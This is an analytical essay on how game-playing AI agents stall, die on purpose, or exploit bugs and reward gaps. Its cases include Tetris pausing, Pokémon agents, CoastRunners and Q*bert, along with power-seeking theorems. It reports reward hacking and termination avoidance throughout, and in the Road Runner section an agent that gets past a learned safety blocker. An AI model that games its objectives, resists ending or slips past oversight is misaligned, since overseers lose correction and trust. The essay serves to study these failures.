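The best-known example of stalling is a paused game of Tetris. Tom Murphy's *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (2013) describes a program that plays Nintendo games. The program examined a short recording of a person playing, looked for values in the console's memory that tended to rise, such as the score or the level number, and treated any rise in those values as progress. To choose its inputs, it simulated about 40 continuations of up to 13 seconds each, committed to the most promising next ten frames, and started again.

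A Tetris player packs falling pieces into complete rows, and the game ends when the pile reaches the top. Placing a piece earns a few points even if it fits badly, which may be why Murphy's program piled up pieces without ever completing a row. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, it pressed pause and never resumed. The inputs it tried included pause because the person in the recording had pressed the same button to start the game.

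This program searched for good inputs and had no policy or training, so it is not evidence of what reinforcement learning produces. But it is clearer evidence of planning than most of the trained agents, because it simulated what would follow before it chose to pause.

The program also paused in Bubble Bobble, but that pause improved its position, so it was not termination avoidance in the sense used here. On its last life, with monsters closing in, the program paused for about 1,000 frames, or 17 seconds, and kept trying new ways to continue until it found a good one. It then resumed and killed three monsters.

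Ten years later, a reinforcement learner did something similar to the Tetris pause. In the video *Training AI to Play Pokemon with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the programmer Peter Whidden presented an agent that learned to play Pokémon Red, a 1996 game about catching creatures and fighting battles with them. The agent fought every battle whether or not it could win, so Whidden added a penalty for losing. According to Mein-MMO's *Artificial intelligence should solve the problems of humanity*, the agent then stopped pressing the A button once its last Pokémon had fainted, which kept it on the battle screen and avoided the penalty.

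A lost battle did not end the training episode. After a defeat, the player reappears at the last Pokémon Center visited, or at home, and carries on. *Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025), which Whidden co-authored, reports that the agent in the video always played for 81,920 steps. GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym* also describes a fixed length, but gives it as two hours of game time, which seems too short for that many steps. By stalling, the agent avoided one penalty but gave up whatever it could have earned in the rest of the episode.

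Stalling to avoid a defeat is worthwhile only if the penalty for losing is larger than the discounted value of playing on afterward. At γ = 0.99, an agent that expects 0.01 points per step after a defeat expects a discounted total of 1 point, which is enough to cancel a penalty of 1. Whidden's agent earned reward for seeing new things, and a defeat sent it back to places it had already seen, so it probably had little to gain soon afterward.

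Pleines and colleagues did not penalise lost battles. Their standard agent lost its whole team about nine times per run, compared with about twice for skilled human players. They describe several ways their agents exploited the rewards, but they don't mention stalling on the defeat screen. This fits the view that the penalty caused the stalling, though the two projects also differed in other ways.

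### The Pokémon Center

Whidden's agent also avoided Pokémon Centers, where players heal their team. Its reward was based on the total level of the Pokémon in its team. On one visit, it used the Center's computer to put some of its Pokémon into storage. GamesRadar reports that the total level dropped sharply, the agent lost a lot of reward at once, and it then stayed away until Whidden changed the rewards.

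Ordinary trial-and-error learning is enough to explain this behavior, which press accounts compared to trauma. After a large loss, training makes the actions that led up to it less likely, and here those included entering the building as well as using the computer. The agent would have done best to go in, heal its team and leave the computer alone. It could also have restored the total by taking the Pokémon back out of storage.

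The deposit may not be the only reason the avoidance lasted. When Pleines and colleagues removed their reward for healing, average visits to Pokémon Centers fell from 19 per run to 0.04. Healing mostly helps in later battles, and their agents hardly learned to seek it without a direct reward. Whidden's agent might therefore have made little use of the Centers even without the accident.

### Declining to play

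Some Atari agents have avoided losing points by not playing. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) explain in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* that random play in Tennis and Pitfall loses far more points than it gains, so agents effectively learn to do nothing, which in Tennis means not serving.

A beginner is in the situation described in the table's first row, since serving leads to lost points and waiting carries no penalty. A good player would win points by serving, but an agent that never serves doesn't get the practice it needs to become one.

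Pommerman, a research version of the video game Bomberman, has a similar trap. Players need bombs to clear a path and defeat opponents, but an agent that places them at random often blows itself up, so agents learning from scratch have tended to stop placing bombs and keep out of danger. This passive play sometimes wins because opponents blow themselves up. Judging whether a passive agent is stalling therefore requires knowing whether it would win more often by attacking.

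A game can also run forever because of a bug in the emulator, the software that imitates the old console. When Toromanoff and colleagues removed the time limit from Atari games, such a bug kept some episodes of BattleZone and Yar's Revenge from ending. Even 20 hours of random actions neither earned a reward nor ended the game. Random actions are a useful check because they should eventually restart a game that an agent has merely paused or declined to begin.

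Agents may also last a long time because they play well. In Atlantis and Enduro, which are easy for trained agents, the agent never dies and its score rises roughly in proportion to the time allowed, so its score in a 30-minute game is about six times its score in a 5-minute one.

### When every further step pays

The agents that paused or declined to serve were avoiding a loss. An agent can also delay the end of a game because it earns reward by continuing, as in the last row of the table. A famous example is a boat-racing agent that circled for points and never finished the race.

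Pleines and colleagues found a newer example of stalling in Pokémon Red. They rewarded their agents for restoring health, and restoring four-fifths of one Pokémon's health earned as much as completing a story event. Agents that started with Bulbasaur learned to fight wild Zubats in a cave. Both Pokémon have a move that drains the opponent's health to restore their own, so the battles were nearly endless and produced steady healing rewards. Before Bulbasaur could faint, the agent took it to a Pokémon Center and collected another reward.

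These agents healed about 400 times per run, compared with 13 times for agents that started with the Pokémon Squirtle and 23 for human players. None of them reached Cerulean City, the next town. When the researchers removed the healing reward, 26% of Bulbasaur runs reached the city. This is good evidence that the reward caused the endless battles, since the rest of the game stayed the same.

The same problem can arise when nobody intends to reward survival. In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns from recordings of an expert. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a given move came from the expert, and the agent's reward rises with D. One common reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative because D lies between 0 and 1. The end of an episode usually counts as 0, so almost any further step is better than finishing.

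Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, work through a small example. The expert moves from a first state to a second and then to the goal. An agent could instead go from the second state back to the first, and only then finish. The discriminator gives the first move a reward of about 0.30, the final move 0.48, and the move back approximately nothing, since the expert never made it. With γ = 0.99, the two routes are worth

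- expert's route: 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.48 ≈ 0.77
- route with one loop: 0.30 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.30 + 0.97 × 0.48 ≈ 1.06

The agent scores more by looping than by copying the expert. The expert's route would score higher only if the first move earned less than about 2% of the final move's reward, and here it earns 63%.

Another common formula, log D, is never positive, so the agent instead tends to end the episode as soon as possible to stop the penalties. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this termination bias. If the expert's task was to keep a simulated robot walking, an agent trained this way may do best by falling over at once.

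Even a reward formula that can give both positive and negative values may cause trouble early in training. An untrained agent is easy to tell from an expert, so most of its moves earn negative rewards. Kostrikov and colleagues note that such agents commonly end the episode early instead of trying to imitate the expert.

They fixed this by keeping an agent that has finished in a permanent final state, for which the discriminator learns a reward. At γ = 0.99, staying in that state forever is worth 99 times its reward per step, so even a small learned reward can outweigh the reward from looping. If the expert always finishes, the final state looks expert-like and becomes attractive, whereas falling does not if the expert never falls.

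This works less well when an episode can end in several ways. *Addressing reward bias* points out that a task may have both successful and unsuccessful endings. An agent rewarded simply for finishing could then collect that reward by failing.

The bias can also make imitation look better than it is. If the goal is to stay upright, an always-positive reward encourages the agent to do so whatever the discriminator has learned. Kostrikov and colleagues warn that a reward with the right sign may produce good results even without expert recordings. Long survival in such a task is therefore weak evidence that the agent has copied the expert.

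### Death as a way of moving

Many games give the player several lives, so losing one doesn't end the episode. It usually moves the character somewhere else, which can be an advantage.

In Bubble Bobble, Murphy's program wasted its first few lives. Dying returned the dinosaur to a corner of the screen, and Murphy thought the program died to get there quickly. Its Mario also jumped into the first pit of a level. According to Murphy, the values his program tried to raise did not include the number of lives, and going back one screen was a small loss compared with the other options it had found.

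Once the dinosaur was on its last life, the program became careful and began to pause. The goal and the search method had not changed, but the next death would end the game. An observer might conclude that the program was indifferent to death or determined to survive, depending on whether they saw only the early lives or only the last one.

Murphy notes that the program also had to simulate past the moment when the character reappears, or it could not avoid death properly. This is because the memory values it used change very little when Mario falls into a pit, and reflect the loss only when the game sends him back to an earlier point.

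Reinforcement learners have also died on purpose in the Atari game Road Runner, where the player is a bird that collects seed for points while running from a coyote. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an exploit, already known from earlier work, in which the agent lets itself be killed at a precise moment on Level 1. It then has to repeat part of that level, where it earns more points than it could on Level 2.

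Level 2 is worth less only because the agent plays it badly. Suppose a life is worth 10 points on the familiar part of Level 1 and 2 points on Level 2. An agent with a life to spare gains 8 points by dying before Level 1 ends. With practice, it might earn 15 points on Level 2, but it doesn't get that practice if it keeps dying on Level 1. Like the Tennis agents, it makes the best choice for its current skill, and that choice keeps it from improving.

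Saunders and colleagues tried to stop these deaths. For four and a half hours of training, a person watched the agent and blocked every action about to get it killed on Level 1. They then trained a network, the Blocker, to make the same decisions, and let it take over. This worked at first, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. The agent had learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait for the coyote there. The Blocker's training data presumably contained few examples of this position, so it did not block the fatal actions.

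The agent had reached the same result by a new route, which suggests that the reward for dying, rather than a habit of moving in a particular way, sustained the behaviour. Random exploration could have taken the agent to the corner, and the extra points would then have made it take that route more often, so the result does not show that it set out to fool the Blocker.

The pattern of rewards helps distinguish these deaths from accidents. The death rate had also jumped a few times earlier in training, but reward fell each time, as expected if the agent was just playing badly. The later rise coincided with the new exploit. After the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training examples, deaths fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001.

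A penalty alone was less reliable. In another version, the researchers let the agent die but made the penalty too large for any later reward to offset. The agent still sometimes got stuck in a policy that led to quick deaths and huge negative scores. Repeated deaths are therefore not enough to show that an agent benefits from dying. The researchers studied a similar failure more closely in Pong and traced it to forgetting. The agent learned to avoid the forbidden area, stopped encountering it, gradually lost what it had learned, and had to make the mistake again.

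Ending the training episode at each death would also remove the incentive to die in Road Runner, because the points from repeating Level 1 would no longer count. Researchers trained several well-known Atari agents this way, including the early general Atari player DQN and its successor Rainbow. Toromanoff and colleagues advise against it because it gives the agent extra information about the game and makes comparisons unfair.

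### Slow wins and aimless deaths

An agent may take a long time to finish a game without trying to avoid the end. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero, became known for shuffling its pieces or making unnecessary moves in won endings when a quick checkmate was available. Its reward depended only on the result and was not discounted, so a win in 10 moves was worth the same as a win in 60. AlphaGo gave up points in won games for the same reason, since its reward did not depend on the margin of victory.

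Leela's developers dealt with the stalling by having the program predict how many moves were left and prefer shorter wins. The remedy supports the explanation, because a slight preference is enough to decide between equally good wins but would not have been enough if Leela had been stalling to avoid a loss. If each move lowers the reward by 0.0001, fifty unnecessary moves lower it by 0.005, which makes a quick win better than a slow one but is tiny compared with a loss of 1.

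Discounting would also have made Leela finish won games faster. At γ = 0.99, a win after 60 moves is worth 0.55 and a win after 10 is worth 0.90. But discounting also encourages a losing agent to drag out the game, because a later loss counts for less. A penalty for each move discourages delay by both winning and losing agents.

An agent can also seem to die on purpose when it is indifferent between its options. When Murphy's program played Pac-Man, it dodged ghosts very well until it was far from the last 13 dots. None of the continuations it examined reached a dot, so it rated none above the others and ran into the ghosts. This death gained nothing, unlike the early death in Bubble Bobble that moved the dinosaur to a useful place. If the program had looked further ahead, it would probably have found the dots and stayed alive.

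### What time limits and no-progress rules change

Whether a time limit discourages stalling depends on what happens when time runs out. If an agent faces a certain loss of 1 but can stall for the last 100 steps before the limit, it avoids the loss entirely when a timeout counts as a draw. Even if a timeout counts as a loss, stalling reduces the discounted loss to 0.37 at γ = 0.99. To make the agent accept defeat immediately, the designer would have to set the timeout penalty above 2.7, or above 23,000 if 1,000 steps remained.

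A penalty per step is a more practical deterrent. With no time limit, any penalty above 0.01 per step makes it better to accept a loss of 1 than to stall forever. But the penalty also applies to agents that are trying to win, and setting it too high may make them give up. At 0.02 per step, a certain win of 1 that takes 200 steps is worth about −1.6 at the start, so the agent would do better to lose at once.

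Toromanoff and colleagues recommended a different rule for Atari. Instead of the usual limit of 5 or 30 minutes, an episode can run for up to 100 hours, but it ends if the agent goes 5 minutes without any reward. This stops emulator bugs and agents that never serve from holding up training indefinitely, while letting a good agent keep playing. Rainbow's average score was 15% of the human world record with a 5-minute limit, 17% with a 30-minute limit and 25% under the new rule.

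The rule does little to change what the agent prefers. Five minutes is 18,000 frames, or 4,500 decisions at the usual rate of one every four frames, and an agent with γ = 0.99 gives almost no weight to anything that far away. Being cut off also carries no penalty, so a Tennis agent that doesn't serve would still have no reason to start. The rule also doesn't stop agents that stall for reward, such as the Bulbasaur agents, because their healing rewards would keep resetting the five-minute timer.

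Chess has its own no-progress rule, under which a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. A winning program therefore has a deadline for making progress, and a losing program that shuffles its pieces until then earns a draw, worth half a point, rather than just delaying a loss.

Recent Pokémon projects have tried several other arrangements. Pleines and colleagues gave each episode a budget of 10,240 steps and added 2,048 for every story event the agent completed. An agent that froze on the defeat screen would run out of steps fairly soon, while one that made progress could play for over 100,000 steps. They introduced the budget mainly to vary the agent's experience by keeping its parallel copies of the game from all restarting together. It probably did little to make the agent value progress more, because with their discount factor of γ = 0.997,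 a reward 2,048 steps away counts for only 0.2% of its value.

Trained with Whidden's fixed 81,920 steps instead, the agent also reached Cerulean City but avoided battles and menus to save steps for exploring. A fixed limit can therefore discourage delay by making time scarce, but it may also discourage useful activities that take time.

In March 2025, another team announced in *Beating Pokemon Red with RL and <10M Parameters* that its reinforcement learning system could complete the whole game. *The Environment*, part of the team's account of the project, explains that they started with fixed-length episodes like Whidden's and then tried lengths that grew during play. They finally decided to end an episode only when the agent completed the game or could no longer do so. Scripts handled some tasks, such as throwing away surplus items and solving certain puzzles.

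The team also periodically cleared the agent's record of explored places without restarting the game, so the agent could again earn exploration rewards in places it had already visited. That would weaken one likely reason for Whidden's agent to stall, because a character sent back by a defeat would eventually find something worth exploring. The team did not test this effect separately. *Actually Coding the RL System* reports that better training settings later cut a full training run from a day to seven hours.

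Idling and looping were still common in simpler systems in 2026. In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) trained agents on the opening minutes of Pokémon Red. Without countermeasures, 28% of the agent's actions were to do nothing and another 32% were presses of the A button. Agents also paced back and forth between two tiles to collect small rewards for moving. The researchers added penalties for revisiting tiles, repeating actions and staying still, and they removed the menu buttons. Doing nothing fell to 7.5% of actions, and the share of episodes with loops fell from 41.2% to 4.7%.

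These figures are less impressive than they look, because Mudireddy and Patibandla defined a loop by the same repeated visits and actions that they penalised. A better measure is whether agents finish their tasks more often. With the penalties, agents left the first house in about 65% of episodes and won the first battle about half the time, but the researchers do not give the rates without penalties. The first penalties they tried made training collapse, so they cut them about tenfold, to between 0.02 and 0.2.

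## How can strategic acquisition be told apart from exploiting a bug?

Some of the endless games in the previous section came from faults in the software, while others followed the rules. An emulator bug kept Yar's Revenge running forever, but the Pokémon agents fought Zubats endlessly using moves that worked as the game's designers intended. A behaviour that depends on a bug may disappear with the next software update, whereas one that depends on the rules may turn up in any game with similar rules.

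### Four tests

The design test is whether the rules, as the designers meant them, allow the move. It is the most obvious test but often the hardest to apply, because designers rarely write down all their assumptions.

The patch test is to fix the suspected bug and see whether the behaviour survives. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from NERO, a game in which players train robots by evolution, in which the program copies the best performers with random changes. A bug in the game engine let the robots evolve a wiggle that took them straight up walls. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots walked around the walls instead. The robots stopped climbing but still got past the walls, so the test's result can depend on whether the behaviour is defined by its method or by what it achieves.

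The patch must also be fair, meaning that it restores what the designers intended and changes nothing else. Removing the ramps from hide-and-seek would end ramp locking, but it would also create a different game.

The use test is whether the agent later uses what it acquired. Dharna and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent that earned reward for obtaining items in Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building. It learned to click on an item in the recipe book and close the inventory too early, which made the item appear without being crafted. The reward function counted the item, but the agent couldn't use it; a crafting table obtained this way, for example, could not make a pickaxe. Agents that had learned to make real tools had good reason to avoid the trick, because many later rewards depended on having those tools.

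The version test is whether the strategy still works in another implementation of the same game. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network's imitation of the shooting game Doom. In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that kept the monsters from firing or made their fireballs vanish as they formed. Dharna and colleagues explain that such a strategy fails in the real game because it relies on situations the imitation gets wrong.

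The design, patch and version tests help to establish whether a behaviour relies on a bug. The use test addresses whether the thing acquired had instrumental value. These are separate questions, so a behaviour can be both strategic acquisition and a bug exploit.

### Hide-and-seek's physics exploits

Baker and colleagues count box surfing as one of the six stages of strategy in hide-and-seek, but in the same paper they list it among the unwanted behaviours that came from small inaccuracies in the environment. Both descriptions are reasonable, since surfing got seekers into the forts but relied on a quirk of the physics.

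A fair patch would stop agents from pushing themselves along while off the ground. Seekers could no longer surf, so surfing would fail the patch test. But hiders would also have no reason to lock every spare box, although locking breaks no rule and uses no bug. A behaviour that disappears after a patch may therefore be a legal response to another agent's exploit rather than an exploit itself.

Before the arena had a boundary, hiders ran away behind a movable wall. They needed no physics error to do this, because no rule prohibited leaving. Accounts differ on how common this was. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders would always win this way, but according to OpenAI's list of exploits, as reproduced by Packt Hub, hiders ran endlessly with a box only "in rare cases". Once the researchers had added walls and a penalty for straying, running away failed the patch test, but hiding behind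 objects survived it.

Both teams also exploited the physics of the ramps. Packt Hub lists a trick in which seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves upwards. The designers had provided ramps for getting over walls, so the seekers were using the intended tool, but in a way the simulation should not have allowed.

The hiders found that if they pushed a ramp into a corner of the arena at just the right angle, it passed through the wall and the seekers could no longer reach it. This was opponent denial, because the hiders benefited only from the seekers not having the ramp. It was also a bug exploit, because solid objects are not supposed to pass through walls. An act can be both because denial is defined by where the benefit comes from and bug exploitation by what makes the act possible.

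The simpler single-room version of the game comes close to a patch test. Agents there lost reward if they took an object outside the arena, which discouraged them from pushing the ramp out of the world, but the hiders still kept it from the seekers by pulling it into their own room. Denial therefore did not depend on the physics error. This evidence is weaker than a patched version of the main game would provide, because the single-room version was a separate game with a different layout.

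### When the game works and the objective does not

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the company trained an agent on this score, assuming the score would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets, timing each circle so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

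The circling passes the design test because the targets are meant to be hit and to reappear. There is no bug to repair, and the trick should work in any version with the same course and scoring. But it fails the use test because the points were the reward itself, and the agent did not use them for anything. CoastRunners is therefore not evidence that agents gather things for their instrumental value, although it is a famous case of an agent collecting something endlessly.

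The problem came from the combination of the score and the course. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an agent running the full race hits 40 targets in 100 seconds. An agent that circles and hits three targets every 6 seconds would hit 50 in the same time, so circling is better. If the targets took 10 seconds to reappear, it would hit only 30, and racing would be better. Dharna and colleagues similarly doubt that the agent would have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out differently or the course had no lagoon.

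Tom Murphy's program avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game forever, which is much like the case of the circling boat. The pause button worked as intended, and any version of Tetris with a pause button would allow the same move. Pausing forever broke no rule, but it defeated the purpose of the game. Unlike in Bubble Bobble, the program never used the time it gained.

In both cases the game worked as designed and the program pursued its objective, but the result was not what anyone wanted. The gap was in the objective, not the game's code, so it needs a different fix from a bug. OpenAI could have rewarded the boat's finishing position, and Murphy could have removed his program's access to the pause button.

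Exploiting a gap in the objective can also look like restraint towards an opponent. Dharna and colleagues report that researchers rewarded agents in small StarCraft II battles for damaging enemy units, including their shields. When an enemy's shields could grow back, the agents kept it alive, let it recover and then damaged it again for more reward.

### The Q\*bert bug

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid, changing the colour of each cube while avoiding enemies. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) trained neural networks to play the Atari version with an evolution strategy. The method made 798 randomly altered copies of a network, had each play a game, and combined the 50 highest scorers into the next network. Unlike most reinforcement learning, this method uses only the total score of each game, which played the same role as a return.

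In one of three training runs, the network learned to finish the first level in a way that kept the game from moving on to the next level. The cubes began to blink, and the agent hopped about, apparently at random, while the score rose to nearly a million. Lehman and colleagues put the previous record for such programs at about 24,000. But the trick was unreliable, and the network scored poorly in 22 of 30 test games, so its average was about 263,000. The networks from the other two runs averaged about 17,000 and 5,000.

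Some Atari players suspected a fault in the emulator. In a forum thread that mckafka99 (2018) started, a player reported producing the glitch on a real console by following the agent's route, pausing for a split second when the level ended, and then moving. Another player remembered seeing it years earlier. The fault therefore seems to be in the game's own code. The arcade original is a different program, and the BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* reports that Warren Davis, who worked on it, doubted that it would behave the same way.

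The strategy works on both an emulator and a console but probably not in the arcade. The version test is most useful when researchers try several versions like this, because they can locate the bug by seeing where the strategy stops working.

In a second thread, opened by LS650 (2018), a player later suggested a cause. The game stores the horizontal positions of its moving objects in consecutive memory cells, immediately followed by the timer for the end-of-level bonus. If the snake that chases the player moves one row too far as the level ends, the game may keep writing the snake's position over the timer. The timer would then never reach zero, so the level would never end. The player had not tested this theory. If it is right, the agent's score came from a level that should already have finished.

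Chrabaszcz and colleagues' agent also learned to jump off the pyramid when an enemy was next to it. The enemy followed and died, the agent collected points for the kill, and then it repeated the move. Whether this is a bug depends on whether the agent lost a life by jumping. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that it lost one each time but earned enough points to win an extra one. That would be a legal trade, and the extra life would pass the use test because the agent used it for the next jump. Lehman and colleagues write that the game failed to count the agent's death, which would make it a bug.

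The second account is more likely. A player in mckafka99's thread described the same trick from experience and also said the death did not count. Chrabaszcz also co-authored Lehman and colleagues' later paper, so the later paper may correct the earlier one.

### A legal move that crashed the opponent

In 1997, students in an AI class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to compete at five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry was a neural network trained by evolution. The network could choose extremely distant squares, and it learned to play one immediately. Many opposing programs expanded their stored copy of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed. The network then won by forfeit, as Lehman and colleagues report.

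The rules appear to have allowed these moves, since every square exists on an infinite board, although Lehman and colleagues call them "non-existent". The fault was in the opponents' programs. A program that stored only the occupied squares would have needed very little memory for the distant move, and could then have used its free turn to get ahead.

This was also denial, but an unusual form of it, because the resource was outside the game, on the opponent's computer. The distant stone was useless for making a row of five and helped only by using up memory that the opponent needed. There is no sign that the network had any information about memory. Evolution kept the networks that played far away because doing so led to wins.

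### The cases compared

In the table, a question mark means that the answer follows from how the behaviour works, without a reported test.

| Behaviour | Allowed by design? | Survives a repair? | Gain used later? | Works in another version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiders lock ramps away | yes | nothing to repair | yes, it protects the fort | yes |
| Seekers surf on boxes | no | no? | yes, to enter the fort | only with the same movement error? |
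| Hiders run off behind a box | no rule against it | no | yes, as a shield | only without a boundary? |
| Hiders push a ramp out of the world | no | the method no?, the denial yes | yes, it protects the fort | only with similar physics? |
| Seekers launch themselves off a ramp | no | no? | yes, to get over walls | only with similar physics? |
| Boat circles for points | yes | nothing to repair | no | yes, with the same course and scoring? |
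| Q\*bert agent scores on blinking cubes | no | no? | no | on a console yes, in the arcade probably not |
| Q\*bert agent lures enemies off the pyramid | probably not | no? | yes, it can repeat the jump | on a console yes |
| Tic-tac-toe player moves far away | yes | no? | no | only against programs that crash? |
| Tetris program pauses forever | yes | nothing to repair | no | yes, if there is a pause button? |

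In hide-and-seek, the agents exploited bugs to gain advantages they then used, whereas circling in CoastRunners and pausing in Tetris were legal and led to nothing further. Behavior that relies on a bug can therefore still be acquisition or denial, though the bug is a reason to doubt that the same method will appear elsewhere.

### Names for the same behaviour

Researchers use two main terms for these cases, specification gaming and reward hacking. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define the first as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They count the environment as part of the specification, so their definition includes simulator bugs and covers both box surfing and the circling boat. Lehman and colleagues (2018) had separated badly chosen objectives, bugs, and solutions that were surprising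 but valid.

Recent papers classify specification gaming and reward hacking in different ways. Dharna and colleagues treat them as the same thing, which they divide into flaws in the reward and flaws in the environment. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) also treats the terms as synonyms, but uses "specification gaming" for one of its six types of reward hacking and puts bugs in another. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for behavior during training and "specification gaming" for behavior after a model is in use. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) divides reward hacking into four levels based on what the system exploits, such as superficial features that score well, the evaluator, or the environment.

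Many of the resulting disagreements are only about words. For example, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between a camera and an object, so the person judging it thought it had grasped the object. Dharna and colleagues classify this as a flaw in the reward, while *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists camera-angle tricks under the environment. They agree about what happened and differ only on whether what the judge sees is part of the reward or part of the environment.

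Another example is a six-legged robot that had to walk without its feet touching the ground, and did so by flipping over and walking on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues listed this as a valid solution in 2018, but Dharna and colleagues, who include Lehman and Clune, called the same behaviour an exploit in 2026.

Sometimes the classification of an exploit depends on how researchers fix it. In early StarCraft II experiments, agents learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their units. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought well, which earned the agents reward. The researchers fixed this by changing the boundary, so Dharna and colleagues class it as a flaw in the environment. They note that it would have counted as a flaw in the reward if the researchers had penalised the agents instead.

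Other disagreements are about what the designers wanted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats a formal definition from 2022, under which a reward function is hackable if optimizing it can lower the true reward. People can apply this definition only after deciding what the true reward is. CoastRunners fits easily, because the score rose but the boat stopped finishing races. Box surfing is harder to classify, because it raises the true reward if the goal is for seekers to find hiders, but lowers it if the designers wanted strategies that would also work in the physical world.

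Whether a behaviour counts as a failure may also depend on the project's purpose. Krakovna and colleagues point out that for someone testing a learning algorithm, an exploit is a good sign because it shows the algorithm can find new ways to reach its objective. Chrabaszcz and colleagues presented the Q\*bert bug as evidence of what a simple evolution strategy could do, but someone who wanted a program to play Q\*bert properly would see it as a failure.

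Experiments can settle whether a behaviour persists after its loophole is closed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that studies of reward hacking report this, along with the number of independent runs and the rule for what counts as an exploit. It also warns against combining different mechanisms into a single rate. Most of the older game anecdotes would not meet this standard, as the question marks in the table suggest.

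*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) makes the design test easier by deliberately planting loopholes in games, such as logical bugs and files containing the solution, so researchers know which moves are exploits. Models reliably won more often when they read a planted solution, but triggering a logical bug helped in some games and made little difference in others. Researchers therefore need to measure whether a bug helped the model before concluding that it explains the behaviour.

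## What do theorems about power-seeking say about game agents?

Whether an agent gains by locking ramps away, circling a lagoon or dying on purpose depends on the game's reward. Omohundro and Bostrom claimed more broadly that resources and survival are useful for a wide range of goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of this claim for simplified worlds. It held the world fixed, varied the reward, and determined which actions are best under most possible rewards.

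### Counting goals

Suppose an agent has two exits. One leads to end state A, where it stays for good. The other leads to a hub, from which it can move to end state B, C or D and stay there. The agent earns reward only in its end state. If the four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to have the highest. Three of the four lie beyond the hub, so going to the hub is the better choice for three quarters of the possible goals.

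The argument doesn't require any particular distribution. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 10, to the four end states, and in 18 of them the 10 lies beyond the hub. Turner and colleagues define "most reward functions" by this kind of count. They take a reward function, list every way of reassigning its rewards among the states, and check whether at least as many versions favour one action as favour the other.

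They define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do on average across randomly drawn goals:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for the agent's current state, which it can no longer influence, and V(s) is the highest return it can get from there. The factor in front converts a return into a reward per step. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, A has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the hub has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

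One of their theorems holds for any discount factor. Roughly, if the possibilities after one action include a relabelled copy of all the possibilities after another, most reward functions favour the first action. The hub does not meet this condition, because B, C and D are a step further away than A. With uniform rewards, the share of reward functions that favour the hub is 0.75γ, so at γ = 0.5 it is only 37.5%. A second theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward per step over unlimited time. These agents lose nothing by arriving later, so the three-quarters figure holds for them.

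An action that leads to more power is not always the better choice for most goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, describes an environment in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of goals. This can happen because power is an average of how much an agent can get across goals, while optimality depends only on which action is better, not by how much. If one position is worth 0.6 for each of three goals and another is worth 0.5, 0.5 and 1, the second has the higher average but the first is better for two of the three goals.

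### Pac-Man without the score

Turner and colleagues illustrate the second theorem with Pac-Man. They keep the maze and the ghosts but drop the game's score, and consider a moment when a ghost is just to the player's left. Going left leads to a single "game over" state, while other directions keep thousands of long-run outcomes reachable. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost. The exceptions give more reward for "game over" than for any other outcome the player could reach.

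*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) reduces the example to three endings: the ghost, a cherry and an apple. If the endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, the player should stay alive in four of the six possible orders.

These theorems directly address only one of the three behaviours, termination avoidance. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that discount future rewards very little tend to accumulate resources, and say that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking agents would disempower others.

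Even when applied to survival, the theorem assumes an agent that chooses optimally over a very long horizon. Tom Murphy's search program looked only seconds ahead, and in Pac-Man it ran into the ghosts when the remaining dots were too far away to reach in that time.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner and Tadepalli showed that a similar result holds for agents that aren't optimal, as long as their way of choosing is "retargetable". In the Pac-Man example, this means that whenever some setting of the agent's goals makes it choose the ghost, swapping the values of the endings would make it choose a fruit. An agent that always picks the best ending meets this condition, as does one that picks an ending at random, but an agent that walks into the ghost regardless of its goals does not.

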